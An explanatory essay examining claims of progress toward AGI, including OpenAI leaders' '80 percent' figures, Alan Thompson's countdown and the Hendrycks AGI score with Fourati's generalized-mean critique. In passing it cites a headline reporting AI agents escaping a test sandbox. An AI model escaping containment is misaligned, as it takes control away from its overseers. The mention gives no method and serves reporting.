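# Testing claims of percentage progress toward AGI and forecasts of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter"

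## What a claim about progress toward AGI must state before it can be checked

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it, and their leaders often tell the public how far along they are, either as a fraction of the way there or as a forecast of what AI will be able to do by a certain year. Investors and governments act on these statements, but there is no agreed definition of AGI, so two people can look at the same system and test results and disagree about whether the system is AGI.

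In the late summer of 2026, Mark Chen, chief research officer of OpenAI, said his company was 80 percent of the way to AGI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expects "powerful AI", which he also calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", by late 2026 or early 2027. Both claims appear in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a commentary published by the Chinese news site Huxiu about why people still hesitate to call the newest models AGI.

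Chen's claim of 80 percent progress toward AGI can't be checked without knowing what the percentage measures. If he meant time, counted from OpenAI's opening in 2015, the remaining fifth would take a little under three years and AGI would come in 2029. If he meant the share of human tasks that AI can do, the rest could take six months or thirty years, because the remaining tasks may be the hard ones, and slow progress in 2027 wouldn't count against him. Test scores can't supply the percentage either, because a percentage requires a scale with equal steps and a known end. The forum essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that scores can rank models without showing how much better one is than another, since a small step on a test can be a large step in ability, or the opposite.

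Amodei's forecast includes a date, but the phrase "country of geniuses in a datacenter" does not on its own specify which fields the geniuses must excel in, how many of them would count as a country, or who decides whether they have arrived.

### Where the term came from, and what people mean by it

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). The paper uses the term for machines that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace people "in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They must be able to do tasks such as running a mine or planning a battle, but they need not be conscious.

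Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book and couldn't settle on a title. "Real AI" seemed too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel (2011), in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that he didn't love the term and learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. He also concedes that "general" is a problem, since no real intelligence is totally general, and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means.

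Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the target has since narrowed from anything a person can do, including making coffee and fixing cars, to anything a person can do at a computer, and then to only the "economically valuable" part of that. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, people dropped the physical tasks once it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with laundry and doorknobs. Someone who measures the same machines against the narrower target will report more progress.

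Today's definitions of AGI fall into roughly four kinds. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses economic value, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This leaves unclear which tasks qualify and how many make "most", as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and people checked. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), instead compare an AI's mental abilities with those of a well-educated adult, and warn that their measure does not directly predict automation. François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzle tests, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so a machine that has been trained on the whole internet but learns slowly from new experience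 scores badly. Others define AGI by its effect on the world. *AGI*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists 100 billion dollars in profits and 10 percent growth in world output among the proposed thresholds.

Definitions of AGI measure different things, so the same system can qualify under one and fail under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Of the main families of definition, the claim passed only under the one based on task performance. It failed under three others, and the result under the economic definition was inconclusive for lack of evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself, so the individual results deserve some caution, but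 similar disagreement is easy to find elsewhere. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president, told Musser that AGI came with the first large language models, because you could ask them to do anything. Joscha Bach, a veteran of the early AGI community, replied in effect that a truly intelligent system would need to read far less. Part of the disagreement arises because generality and skill are separate dimensions, as shown by a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the early chatbots, which were general but not very good.

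### Six things to pin down

The psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock popularised a check called the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the future could answer yes or no without first asking what it meant. The forecasting website Metaculus, in its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that has difficulty passing. A claim about AGI passes if it specifies the system, the abilities, the threshold, the date, the probability, and who will judge it on what evidence.

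A claim about progress toward AGI must identify both the model and its harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions. The name of the company isn't enough, because it may have a stronger model internally than the one it sells. The harness matters because a model is always tested inside one, and the setup can change the score. Huxiu's commentary gives a case in which changing only the interface produced scores 37 percentage points apart on the same questions.

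The list of abilities must be fixed before there are any results. Aguilera Briones gives a low mark for generality to any definition that lets a claimant choose or adjust the tasks when making the claim, however high the performance. Fixing the list in advance matters more for AI than for people because AI abilities are so uneven. A system can be very strong at one task and very weak at a closely related one, so the choice of tasks largely determines the verdict.

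A claim about progress toward AGI must define its threshold more precisely than "human-level", because the median adult, the educated adult and the domain expert set very different bars. The bar also depends heavily on the required reliability, as METR's time horizon measure shows. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by foxphilip, explains the calculation. Researchers time skilled people on tasks that last from seconds to many hours, then estimate how a model's chance of success changes with the length of the task. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance equals a chosen level, usually 50 percent. Task length here is the time people take, not the time the model takes. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of 12 hours at 50 percent reliability and 70 minutes at 80 percent, about a tenfold drop.

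A claim needs a specific date, not "soon", and a probability. The date is simple to supply, but people most often leave out the probability. *Vague verbiage in forecasting* repeats Tetlock's complaint that "fuzzy thinking can never be proven wrong". A forecaster who calls an event "likely" can defend the forecast whether or not it happens. A forecaster who gives many events a 70 percent probability is easier to check, because about 70 percent of those events should happen.

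A claim must also state who will judge whether it is correct. Parallel Forecast's *Best practices* gives the example of a question that resolves "yes" if a journal article finds that speech recognition software makes fewer errors than people do. If an article finds that the software makes fewer errors in a few domains but more in most others, someone has to decide how the question resolves. Metaculus leaves that decision to its own administrators, never to the person who wrote the question, but company leaders who declare their own progress have no such restriction.

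A forecast that relies on a test should also name the version, because tests become outdated and are revised. A test is saturated when top systems score near the maximum, so that it no longer tells them apart. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less, which was too short for the models then arriving. After METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, the estimated pace of progress was much faster, as the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out.

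### From a vague sentence to a checkable one

Suppose someone says AI will soon be able to do a software engineer's job. The example below uses invented numbers to show how to make that claim checkable.

1. "AI" becomes a model that any paying customer can use, in whatever harness METR picks.
2. "A software engineer's job" becomes the software tasks on which METR bases its time horizons.
3. "Be able to do" becomes a time horizon of at least 160 hours, about a month of working time, at an 80 percent success rate.
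4. "Soon" becomes the end of 2027.
5. The speaker adds a probability, say 60 percent.
6. METR's published estimate decides. If METR has stopped publishing, or its tasks are too short to measure 160 hours, three engineers whom both sides named in advance decide instead.

The resulting forecast is that there is a 60 percent probability that, by the end of 2027, METR will have published a time horizon of at least 160 hours, at 80 percent success, for a model on sale to the public. This is specific enough that a clairvoyant could say whether it will happen.

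It is also a smaller claim than the one we started with, because it leaves out engineers' meetings, their arguments with customers and their decisions about which tasks are worth doing. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks whether the headline of a question is stronger or weaker than its criteria, and by that standard nobody could report a "yes" here as "AI can now do an engineer's job". Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes this as a tradeoff between rigor and relevance, because the questions that resolve cleanly tend to be about small things. His remedy is to ask a cluster of small questions around the big one. For the engineer, these might also include how many engineers large companies employ, or how much code goes into use without a person reading it.

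### Tests, deployment and the economy

That cluster already mixes three kinds of event that public claims tend to treat as one. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a system with some capability first exists, probably inside the company that made it, when people build it into widely used products, and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or national security.

The gap between a technology's adoption and its economic effects can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. The delay may be shorter for AI, because software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months) and a capable enough AI might help with its own rollout. Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Forecasts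 therefore depend heavily on which milestone they name. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, but for full automation of labor it was 2116.

Success at one stage is weak evidence about the next. David Rein of METR told Science News in 2025 that the benchmark results companies report "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world", though they are reasonable for comparing models with each other. Models have improved greatly since then, but the gap between benchmark results and real-world capabilities hasn't closed. Huxiu's commentary reports that OpenAI's model solved ten open mathematical problems in the summer of 2026, with proofs a computer can check, but also that an AI left to run a small shop in San Francisco fell behind on the rent, approved leave too freely and lost $62,000 in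 four months. The same commentary reports that companies that use AI heavily are more likely to hire, while employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations is 19 percent below the expected level. These findings can be used to argue either that AGI is close or that it is far off, so a claim needs to specify the stage it concerns.

### How much one result should change your mind

Suppose the claim is well formed, the date passes, and the milestone either happened or didn't. A single miss doesn't refute a forecaster who gave 60 percent, since that forecast included a 40 percent chance of a miss. What a result can do is shift belief between two people who expected different things. Tetlock's recipe for two rival commentators is to ask how likely the result was if the first one is right, and how likely if the second one is. The first number divided by the second is the likelihood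 ratio, and it works on the odds you gave the first forecaster beforehand:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if A is right ÷ chance of the result if B is right)

Suppose A gave the 160-hour milestone 60 percent, B gave it 10 percent, and you thought each equally likely to have the better picture of AI. If the milestone arrives, the ratio is 60 ÷ 10, or 6, and your probability that A has the better picture rises to about 86 percent. If it doesn't, the ratio is 40 ÷ 90, and that probability falls to about 31 percent. A hit changes your view more than a miss because B gave the milestone only 10 percent. If B had said 50 percent, a miss would have lowered A only to about 44 percent, because their forecasts would have been closer. Chen's 80 percent can't be used in the formula because it doesn't assign a probability to any particular result.

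With several questions, you can multiply the ratios together only to the extent that each result adds separate evidence. Five coding tests whose scores rise and fall together are closer to one piece of evidence than to five. The political scientist Margaret Levi raised a related worry with Tetlock, that the small events might not add up to the large one. He agreed that they might not, and claimed only that they make it more or less plausible. It therefore helps to choose questions on which the two sides really differ. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 forecasters with strong track records, and produced 75 questions whose answers would significantly change the participants' views on the risks of AI.

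Tetlock would like each side in a public dispute to nominate ten or twenty questions. The winner would be the side that does better on its opponent's questions as well as its own. He wasn't hopeful about recruiting famous people, because their followers already expect them to win, so even a win probably wouldn't improve their standing.

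## OpenAI's "80 percent" and other percentages set by one person's judgement

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, used the "80 percent" figure before Mark Chen did. Brockman said 70 to 80 percent in April 2026 and told a court 80 percent in May. In September he stopped giving percentages and said AGI had arrived. He gave no calculation on any of these occasions, and in April he called the question "a little bit more of a vibe" than science. The only way to work out what the number means is to check possible meanings against everything else he said.

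### What Brockman said, and what he thought was missing

In *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, a Big Technology podcast interview on 1 April 2026, Kantrowitz (2026) asked Brockman whether he agreed with Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, that AGI already existed. Huang had set a modest bar for AGI, an AI agent that builds a briefly viral app worth a billion dollars. Brockman said people could debate it. When Kantrowitz concluded that OpenAI wasn't there yet, Brockman answered, "I'd say I'm basically like 70-80% there."

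In April, Brockman said the problem was that models' abilities were uneven. They were "absolutely superhuman at many tasks" but still struggled with "some very basic tasks" that people can do. He expected AGI "within the next couple of years" and described it as a minimum level of ability. The AI would still be uneven, but it would manage "almost any intellectual task of how you use your computer".

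On 4 May he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. Under questioning by OpenAI's own lawyers, he put progress toward AGI at 80 percent, according to Lopatto and Lawler's live coverage for The Verge. He said the models were smart and capable but "not fully connected to the world", and that society was still working out how to integrate them. Lopatto commented, "This is lol and also lmao." The Information observed that AGI was always present in the trial yet "eluded direct discussion", so the jury had little help understanding what the 80 percent measured.

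The figure hardly moved between the two statements, but the missing part changed. In April it was ability, because models failed at easy things. In May it was access and adoption, which could improve without a better model.

Chen's estimate appeared on 26 August in Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026), a TIME article based on interviews with the company's leaders. iPhone in Canada's *Sam Altman Admits OpenAI Stumbled as Rogue AI Agents Escaped Test Sandbox* (2026) quotes Chen as saying "80% of the way". According to 董's *OpenAI押注Astra*, a summary of the TIME article on a Chinese financial news site, chief executive Sam Altman said that OpenAI wasn't quite at AGI, but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he'd be willing to call AGI. Brockman thought people might look back in two years and see this as the moment AGI was born.

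Eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and Brockman told reporters, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived*. He was less definite about which model had reached AGI. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) quotes him at the same briefing saying, "I think it might be about this model." In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded shortly before the launch, he said it could have been the previous model or might be the next one. Most of what he still wanted by then was control, through guardrails for companies that use AI agents and ways to oversee and track what the agents do. He said safety and alignment were becoming "almost the bottleneck to development".

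### Five things the percentage could mean

The most natural reading is that AI can do 70 to 80 percent of the tasks people do. Brockman used a similar figure moments later in the April interview, when he said that models released around December 2025 went from doing "like 20% of your tasks to like 80%". But if he meant that, AGI had arguably already arrived, because OpenAI's charter defines AGI as outperforming people at "most" valuable work, which on a plain reading means more than half. He could correctly reply that doing a task is easier than outperforming people at it, but the percentage would then need a standard of quality, which he didn't supply.

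It also needs weights for the tasks. If AI can do eight of an accountant's ten tasks and the other two take up half the week, the score is 80 percent by count and 50 percent by hours. Still, anyone could test the task reading by drawing a hundred tasks at random from an agreed list. If the reading is correct, the AI of April 2026 should have failed at 20 to 30 of them.

Brockman might instead have been thinking of abilities, such as memory and reasoning, in which case OpenAI should be able to name the few that fall short. Researchers have published scores calculated from such abilities. But his idea of AGI is a floor, a minimum level of ability, and an average is a poor guide to whether a system reaches it. Ten abilities at 80 percent of the human level average 80 percent, and so do eight at 100 percent and two at zero. The first system needs to improve somewhat at everything, while the second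 lacks two abilities entirely.

Measuring progress by elapsed time gives the most precise predictions. OpenAI started in December 2015, so about 10.3 years had passed by the end of March 2026. If that was a fraction *p* of the total time to AGI, the total is 10.3 ÷ *p* years.

| Progress at the end of March 2026 | Whole journey | Still to go | AGI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14.7 years | 4.4 years | August 2030 |
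| 75% | 13.7 years | 3.4 years | September 2029 |
| 80% | 12.9 years | 2.6 years | October 2028 |

None of these dates matches what Brockman expected. A "couple of years" from April 2026 ends in about April 2028, and he would have had to say 84 percent to match that date. If AGI arrived with Astra on 3 September, five months after the podcast, then OpenAI was 96 percent of the way there at the end of March.

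At a steady pace, 80 percent progress means the time left is a quarter of the time already spent, so each month the figure stays at 80 percent moves the projected arrival 1.25 months later. By the time of Chen's estimate in late August, 80 percent meant the spring of 2029. The date also depends on the starting point, which doesn't have to be 2015. If the count starts at ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, 80 percent at the end of March 2026 gives January 2027. If it starts at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where the field of AI began, the date is 2043.

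A fourth possibility is that the percentage is the share of research problems solved. Altman told Forbes that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but no big one, according to *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, a post on The Verge. That at least implies a list, which someone could publish, cross items off and use to predict which problems would be solved next. Brockman published no such list, but one item may explain both of his spring answers. An AI that can operate any program the way a person does would be better at basic computer tasks and more connected to the world. In the Stratechery interview, he said computer use had now "crossed the threshold" for him. This makes his change of mind more coherent than it first looks, though it would mean that one item accounted for the entire missing 20 percent.

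Brockman's April figure could also be a probability. Asked whether he agreed with Huang, he said "I'm" 70 to 80 percent there, so perhaps he was 70 to 80 percent confident that existing models deserved to be called AGI. Of the five readings, this one fits the September remark best, because a much stronger model could easily persuade someone who was already three-quarters convinced. It fits the other statements badly, because Chen, and Brockman as Lopatto reported him, put OpenAI 80 percent "of the way", which is a distance. The number also cannot be the chance of AGI within a couple of years, because Brockman called that "extremely clear". If the doubt is only about whether the term applies, no future event can settle it without an agreed definition.

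### How hard is the last fifth?

On most of these readings, the date depends on how hard the remaining part is. It may well be harder than everything before it, because people automate the easiest work first. Brockman told Kantrowitz, for example, that OpenAI had become very good at training models on tasks with measurable results, such as maths and programming problems, but that the quality of a poem is much harder to grade. OpenAI also wrote that as automation of its own research progresses, the least automatable tasks will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. If AI does 80 percent of someone's work instantly and none of the rest, that person gets five times as much done, and a faster AI would not increase that further.

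Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thinks the whole framing is wrong. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, discussed Brockman's remark alongside a keynote that Marcus gave in October 2025. Marcus argued that models often go wrong on things unlike their training data, a weakness he wrote about in 1998, and said people had been promising him for 25 years that a little more data would solve it. He wants systems with different parts for different jobs. If he's right that language models don't lead to AGI, being 80 percent of the way through their development tells us nothing about how far away AGI is. But Marcus also said that the gains from scale had begun to fade, and that claim has held up poorly. OpenAI built Astra on its largest training run so far, and the model set new records in biology, chemistry, medicine and physics, as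 Axios reported.

Progress through the last fifth could also be quick, because many of the remaining failures may have the same cause. Brockman told Stratechery that, until recently, an AI could use a piece of software only if somebody had written a connector for it, and a lot of software has no interface for a connector to use. A model that can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard gets access to nearly all of it at once. AI also speeds up the research. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the record can't be attributed to AI alone.

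How long the last 20 percent takes depends on the shape of the curve. If whatever the percentage measures doubles every year, it goes from 80 to 100 percent in under four months. If each year of work instead halves the remaining distance, 80 percent becomes 90 after one year and 95 after two, and reaching 99 takes more than four years. Brockman's figures happen to fit the doubling curve, which goes from 75 percent at the end of March to 100 in early September. Chen's estimate of 80 percent doesn't fit, because that curve would have reached 99 percent by the day his estimate appeared.

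### Thompson's countdown

Alan Thompson, an AI consultant, also sets a percentage by his own judgement, but in public and against a written target. His web page, *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, gives the current figure and a dated log of events. He defines AGI as "a machine that performs at the level of an average (median) human", whom he describes as a 30-year-old woman from India who might work as a product manager. She speaks two languages, can recall about seven items at a time and would score around 1050 out of 1600 on the SAT. She can't build a house, but she can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture, so Thompson's AGI, unlike Brockman's, needs a body.

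The countdown had reached 88 percent with OpenAI's reasoning model o3. It stood at 94 percent in July 2025, when neither a new frontier model from xAI nor gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad changed it. Robots prompted most of the later changes.

| Date | Countdown | Event |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 92% | Google DeepMind's robot model Gemini Robotics-ER |
| September 2025 | 95% | Gemini Robotics 1.5 |
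| November 2025 | 96% | Nested Learning, a Google DeepMind design for models that keep learning after training |
| January 2026 | 97% | A plan by Google and Boston Dynamics to put Gemini models into Atlas robots |
| July 2026 | 98% | Gemini Robotics 2, which controls a whole humanoid robot |

The best part of Thompson's countdown is the IKEA test, which asks whether a robot can assemble flat-pack furniture. In July, he noted that DeepMind's robot succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to screw one in. He judged that less reliable than a median person and left the test as not yet passed. Anyone with a suitable robot and a flat-pack wardrobe could check whether that is still true. Thompson also doesn't raise his percentage because someone announces that AGI has arrived. In March 2026 he logged such an announcement from Mark Gubrud, the earliest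 known user of the term, and left the figure at 97 percent.

The percentage is much weaker than the checklist. The items on the list have no weights, so it's hard to see why any event should be worth one point. January's point came with a plan to combine two companies' technology, while five later robotics results in the first half of 2026 added nothing. In one of them, a model cooked for four minutes and cracked eggs with one hand. The target isn't fixed either, because the same page also defines AGI as matching or beating "any human, in practically every field", a far higher bar than the median.

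The checklist also has no rule for taking points away, and the figure never fell between the spring of 2025 and July 2026. It should fall if a person turns out to have been steering a celebrated robot, or if a new generation of models is less truthful than the last, since truthfulness is on the list. The figure gained four points in the year to July 2026, and at that pace it will reach 100 in January 2027. If no robot can assemble the furniture by then, Thompson will have to slow the countdown or drop the test.

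Brockman's and Thompson's percentages can't be on the same scale. When Brockman said 70 to 80 percent in April, Thompson's countdown stood at 97 percent, even though Thompson's definition of AGI requires roughly what Brockman's does plus the ability to make coffee. On a shared scale, the harder target couldn't have the higher percentage.

### What an insider's number is worth

The best case for Brockman's percentage is that he knew things outsiders couldn't. He had spent much of the previous 18 months on the computing systems behind OpenAI's large training runs, and he had seen a new base model, nicknamed Spud, that he said incorporated about two years of research. A rough number lets someone in that position share an overall impression without revealing trade secrets. He was also right about the direction, since far stronger models followed within months.

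But in the April interview he also said that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year". That prediction drew on the same inside knowledge and could have turned out false. The percentage added nothing to it that anyone could check.

Insiders also have reasons to round up. On the day he gave the 80 percent figure in court, Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). His stake doesn't make the figure wrong, and he may well believe it, but it does mean that outsiders need a way to test his judgement. A log like Thompson's would help. If Brockman had published a figure every quarter since 2020, with a reason for each change, people could see whether it followed the models' abilities or just their release dates.

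His April description of AGI is easier to test than any of his percentages. Testing it requires a list of ordinary computer tasks, chosen by someone outside OpenAI, and a count of how many the AI still can't do.

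## The AGI score that gave GPT-4 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent

*A Definition of AGI*, an October 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks and more than 30 co-authors, gave OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, a score of 27 percent and GPT-5, from August 2025, 57 percent. A score of 100 percent would mean AGI. Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and his co-authors include deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models. They calculated their percentages, unlike Brockman and Thompson, who relied on judgment. They also published the points behind each total, so anyone can see where GPT-5 fell short and recalculate its score under other assumptions.

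### Ten abilities from the study of human intelligence

To count as AGI here, a system must match a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each one. The comparison is with one person, not with the combined knowledge of all experts. A score of 100 is still hard to reach, because it requires mastering everything on the list, which a college degree doesn't guarantee. Calculus is worth two points, so a lawyer who has forgotten how to integrate would score 98 at most.

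"A Definition of AGI" uses the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities to decide what to test. Over about a century, researchers gave people many kinds of mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. They treat each group as a sign of an underlying ability. The theory has three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major IQ tests now follow it.

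The psychologist Kevin McGrew, a co-author of the AGI paper, has listed 16 broad abilities. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares his list with the AGI score and reports that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and built their ten from the rest. They omitted smell, touch and bodily movement because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs.

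Each of the ten abilities is worth 10 points, which the authors divided among narrower skills. They described tasks and gave sample questions rather than writing a fixed exam. To score a model, a person tries the tasks on it, runs the best other tests available at the time, and decides how many points the model has earned.

| Ability | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
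| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the warranty period in a document, correcting typos | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a 14-day trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list, then reversing the list | 2 | 4 |
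| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address the user gave earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Finding a path through a maze, drawing a diagram | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk, comparing two rhythms | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal, moving a pointer | 3 | 3 |
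| Total | | 27 | 57 |

The scores for narrower skills show where GPT-5 lost points. It earned full marks for deduction and planning but none for adaptation, working out a hidden sorting rule when the only feedback is "right" or "wrong". In memory retrieval, it earned four of the six points for producing ideas fluently and none of the four for avoiding hallucinations, or confident false statements. One sample question for that last skill is about Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and a model should point out that he never fought there.

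Since each ability has the same weight, the total is an ordinary average. If each ability is scored as a percentage of the human level, GPT-5's average is:

(90 + 100 + 100 + 70 + 40 + 0 + 40 + 40 + 60 + 30) ÷ 10 = 57

Some copies of *A Definition of AGI* report GPT-5's score as 58 percent because of an adding mistake. In an early version, the summary table gives GPT-5 five points for working memory, but the detailed table lists two points for text, none for sound, one for images and one for combining them, which makes four. The paper's website gives the score as 57 percent.

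GPT-5's 57 percent is an average of very uneven scores. The model averaged 97 percent on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but only 40 percent on the other seven abilities.

### Fourati's case against the average

An average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argued that general intelligence doesn't work that way. People's reasoning depends on their working memory, for example, and the weakest part of a complex machine often limits the whole machine. In his view, an AI that fails completely at an essential ability shouldn't count as general, however high its average.

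Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree. They compare the mind to an engine that its weakest parts hold back, and they warn that an AI could score 90 percent and still be severely limited by a kind of amnesia. That is why they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. Fourati wanted the total itself to reflect the weakness, so he replaced the average with a family of averages called the generalized mean:

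M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) ÷ 10]^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten ability scores, and p sets how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. At p = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) takes its place. At p = −1 the result is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more.

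Suppose a system has two abilities and scores 100 on one and 25 on the other. Its ordinary average is 62.5, its geometric mean is 50 and its harmonic mean is 40. If both scores were 62.5, all three averages would be 62.5, so the gap between the averages measures how uneven the scores are.

Fourati didn't want to pick a single p. He calculated M(p) for values from −1 to 1, drew the curve, and took its average height as the final score:

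area score = ½ × (area under M(p) from p = −1 to p = 1)

He used the early figure of 58 percent for GPT-5. Its score falls from 58 at p = 1 to 50 at p = ½ and 16 at p = 0, and is close to zero at p = −½ and below. GPT-5's area score is 24 percent, and GPT-4, which scored zero on four abilities, gets 7 percent.

### How much depends on one zero

Multiplying anything by zero gives zero, so GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its geometric mean to nothing. Fourati avoided this by replacing every zero with a tiny positive number, a floor of one in a million. That choice determines the 16 percent. On a scale where the human level is 1, GPT-5's nine other scores multiply to:

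0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.009072

With a floor of one in a million, the geometric mean is:

(0.009072 × 0.000001)^(1/10) = 0.157, or about 16 percent

With a floor of one in a thousand, it is:

(0.009072 × 0.001)^(1/10) = 0.313, or about 31 percent

Raising the floor a thousandfold doubles GPT-5's result without any change in the model, because the tenth root of 1,000 is almost exactly 2. Fourati's written formula puts the scores on a scale from 0 to 100 but keeps the floor at one in a million. Taken literally, that makes the floor a hundred times lower relative to the human level and gives a geometric mean of 10 percent.

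The area score also depends on the choice of floor, but is less sensitive to it. The table below uses the same scores as Fourati and changes only the value for memory storage.

| Value used for memory storage (percent of human level) | Geometric mean | Area score |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0 | 0% | 22% |
| 0.0001 (Fourati's floor) | 16% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 29% |
| 1 | 39% | 36% |
| 4 | 45% | 44% |

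Fourati describes the floor as the smallest competence a test could detect. The AGI score is far too coarse to detect one part in a million, because it awards whole points, each worth 10 percent of an ability. A model with 4 percent of a person's ability to store memories could easily have received a zero, and then the last row would be right. If GPT-5 truly stored nothing, the first row would be right. A defender of the method can fairly point out that the area score then moves only from 24 to 22, but the geometric mean of 16 percent doesn't correspond to either case.

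Under this method, a small improvement in a very weak ability can also raise the score a lot. Fourati considered an imaginary successor that matched GPT-5 in everything except memory storage, where it scored 30 percent instead of zero. Its ordinary average would rise from 58 to 61 percent, but its area score would rise from 24 to about 55. That may be right, since a little memory is much more useful than none, but it means a grader can more than double the measure of the system's generality by awarding three points for memory.

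As evidence for his approach, Fourati noted that GPT-5's score of 24 percent was closer than the ordinary average of 58 percent to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a hard puzzle test. Versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 percent on that test. GPT-4's 7 percent was likewise close to the 6 percent it scored on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a set of hard reasoning problems. This is weak support, because test designers choose how hard to make their questions, and an easier test would have matched the ordinary average instead.

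Fourati's most useful result may be a second calculation, which applied the same method to 17 public benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had an area score of 67 percent, only slightly below its ordinary average of 72 percent, because none of its scores were near zero. But the benchmarks didn't test continual learning, which is probably the model's biggest weakness, so that weakness couldn't lower its score. Fourati concluded that no percentage can express progress toward AGI unless the tests cover every essential ability. He added that a system that is severely weak in any of those abilities shouldn't be described as having reached some fraction of AGI, which would rule out using his own 24 percent figure as such a fraction.

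### Would other weights be better?

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted each ability at 10 percent to reward breadth, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The weights make a large difference to GPT-5's score because its abilities are so uneven. It would score 68 percent if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics together counted for half the total, and 46 percent if they counted for a tenth.

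Deciding what counts as one ability also sets weights. McGrew's list treats long-term storage and retrieval as a single ability, but the AGI score counts them separately, so long-term memory makes up a fifth of the total. Merging them into one ability, scored as the average of the two, would leave nine abilities and raise GPT-5's score to 61 percent.

The score also weights the skills within each ability. In auditory processing, speech recognition is worth four points, while rhythm and musical judgement are worth one each. GPT-5 transcribed speech well but failed at rhythm and music, so its auditory score falls from 60 percent to 33 percent if all five auditory skills count equally. Weighting skills equally within every ability lowers its total to 53 percent.

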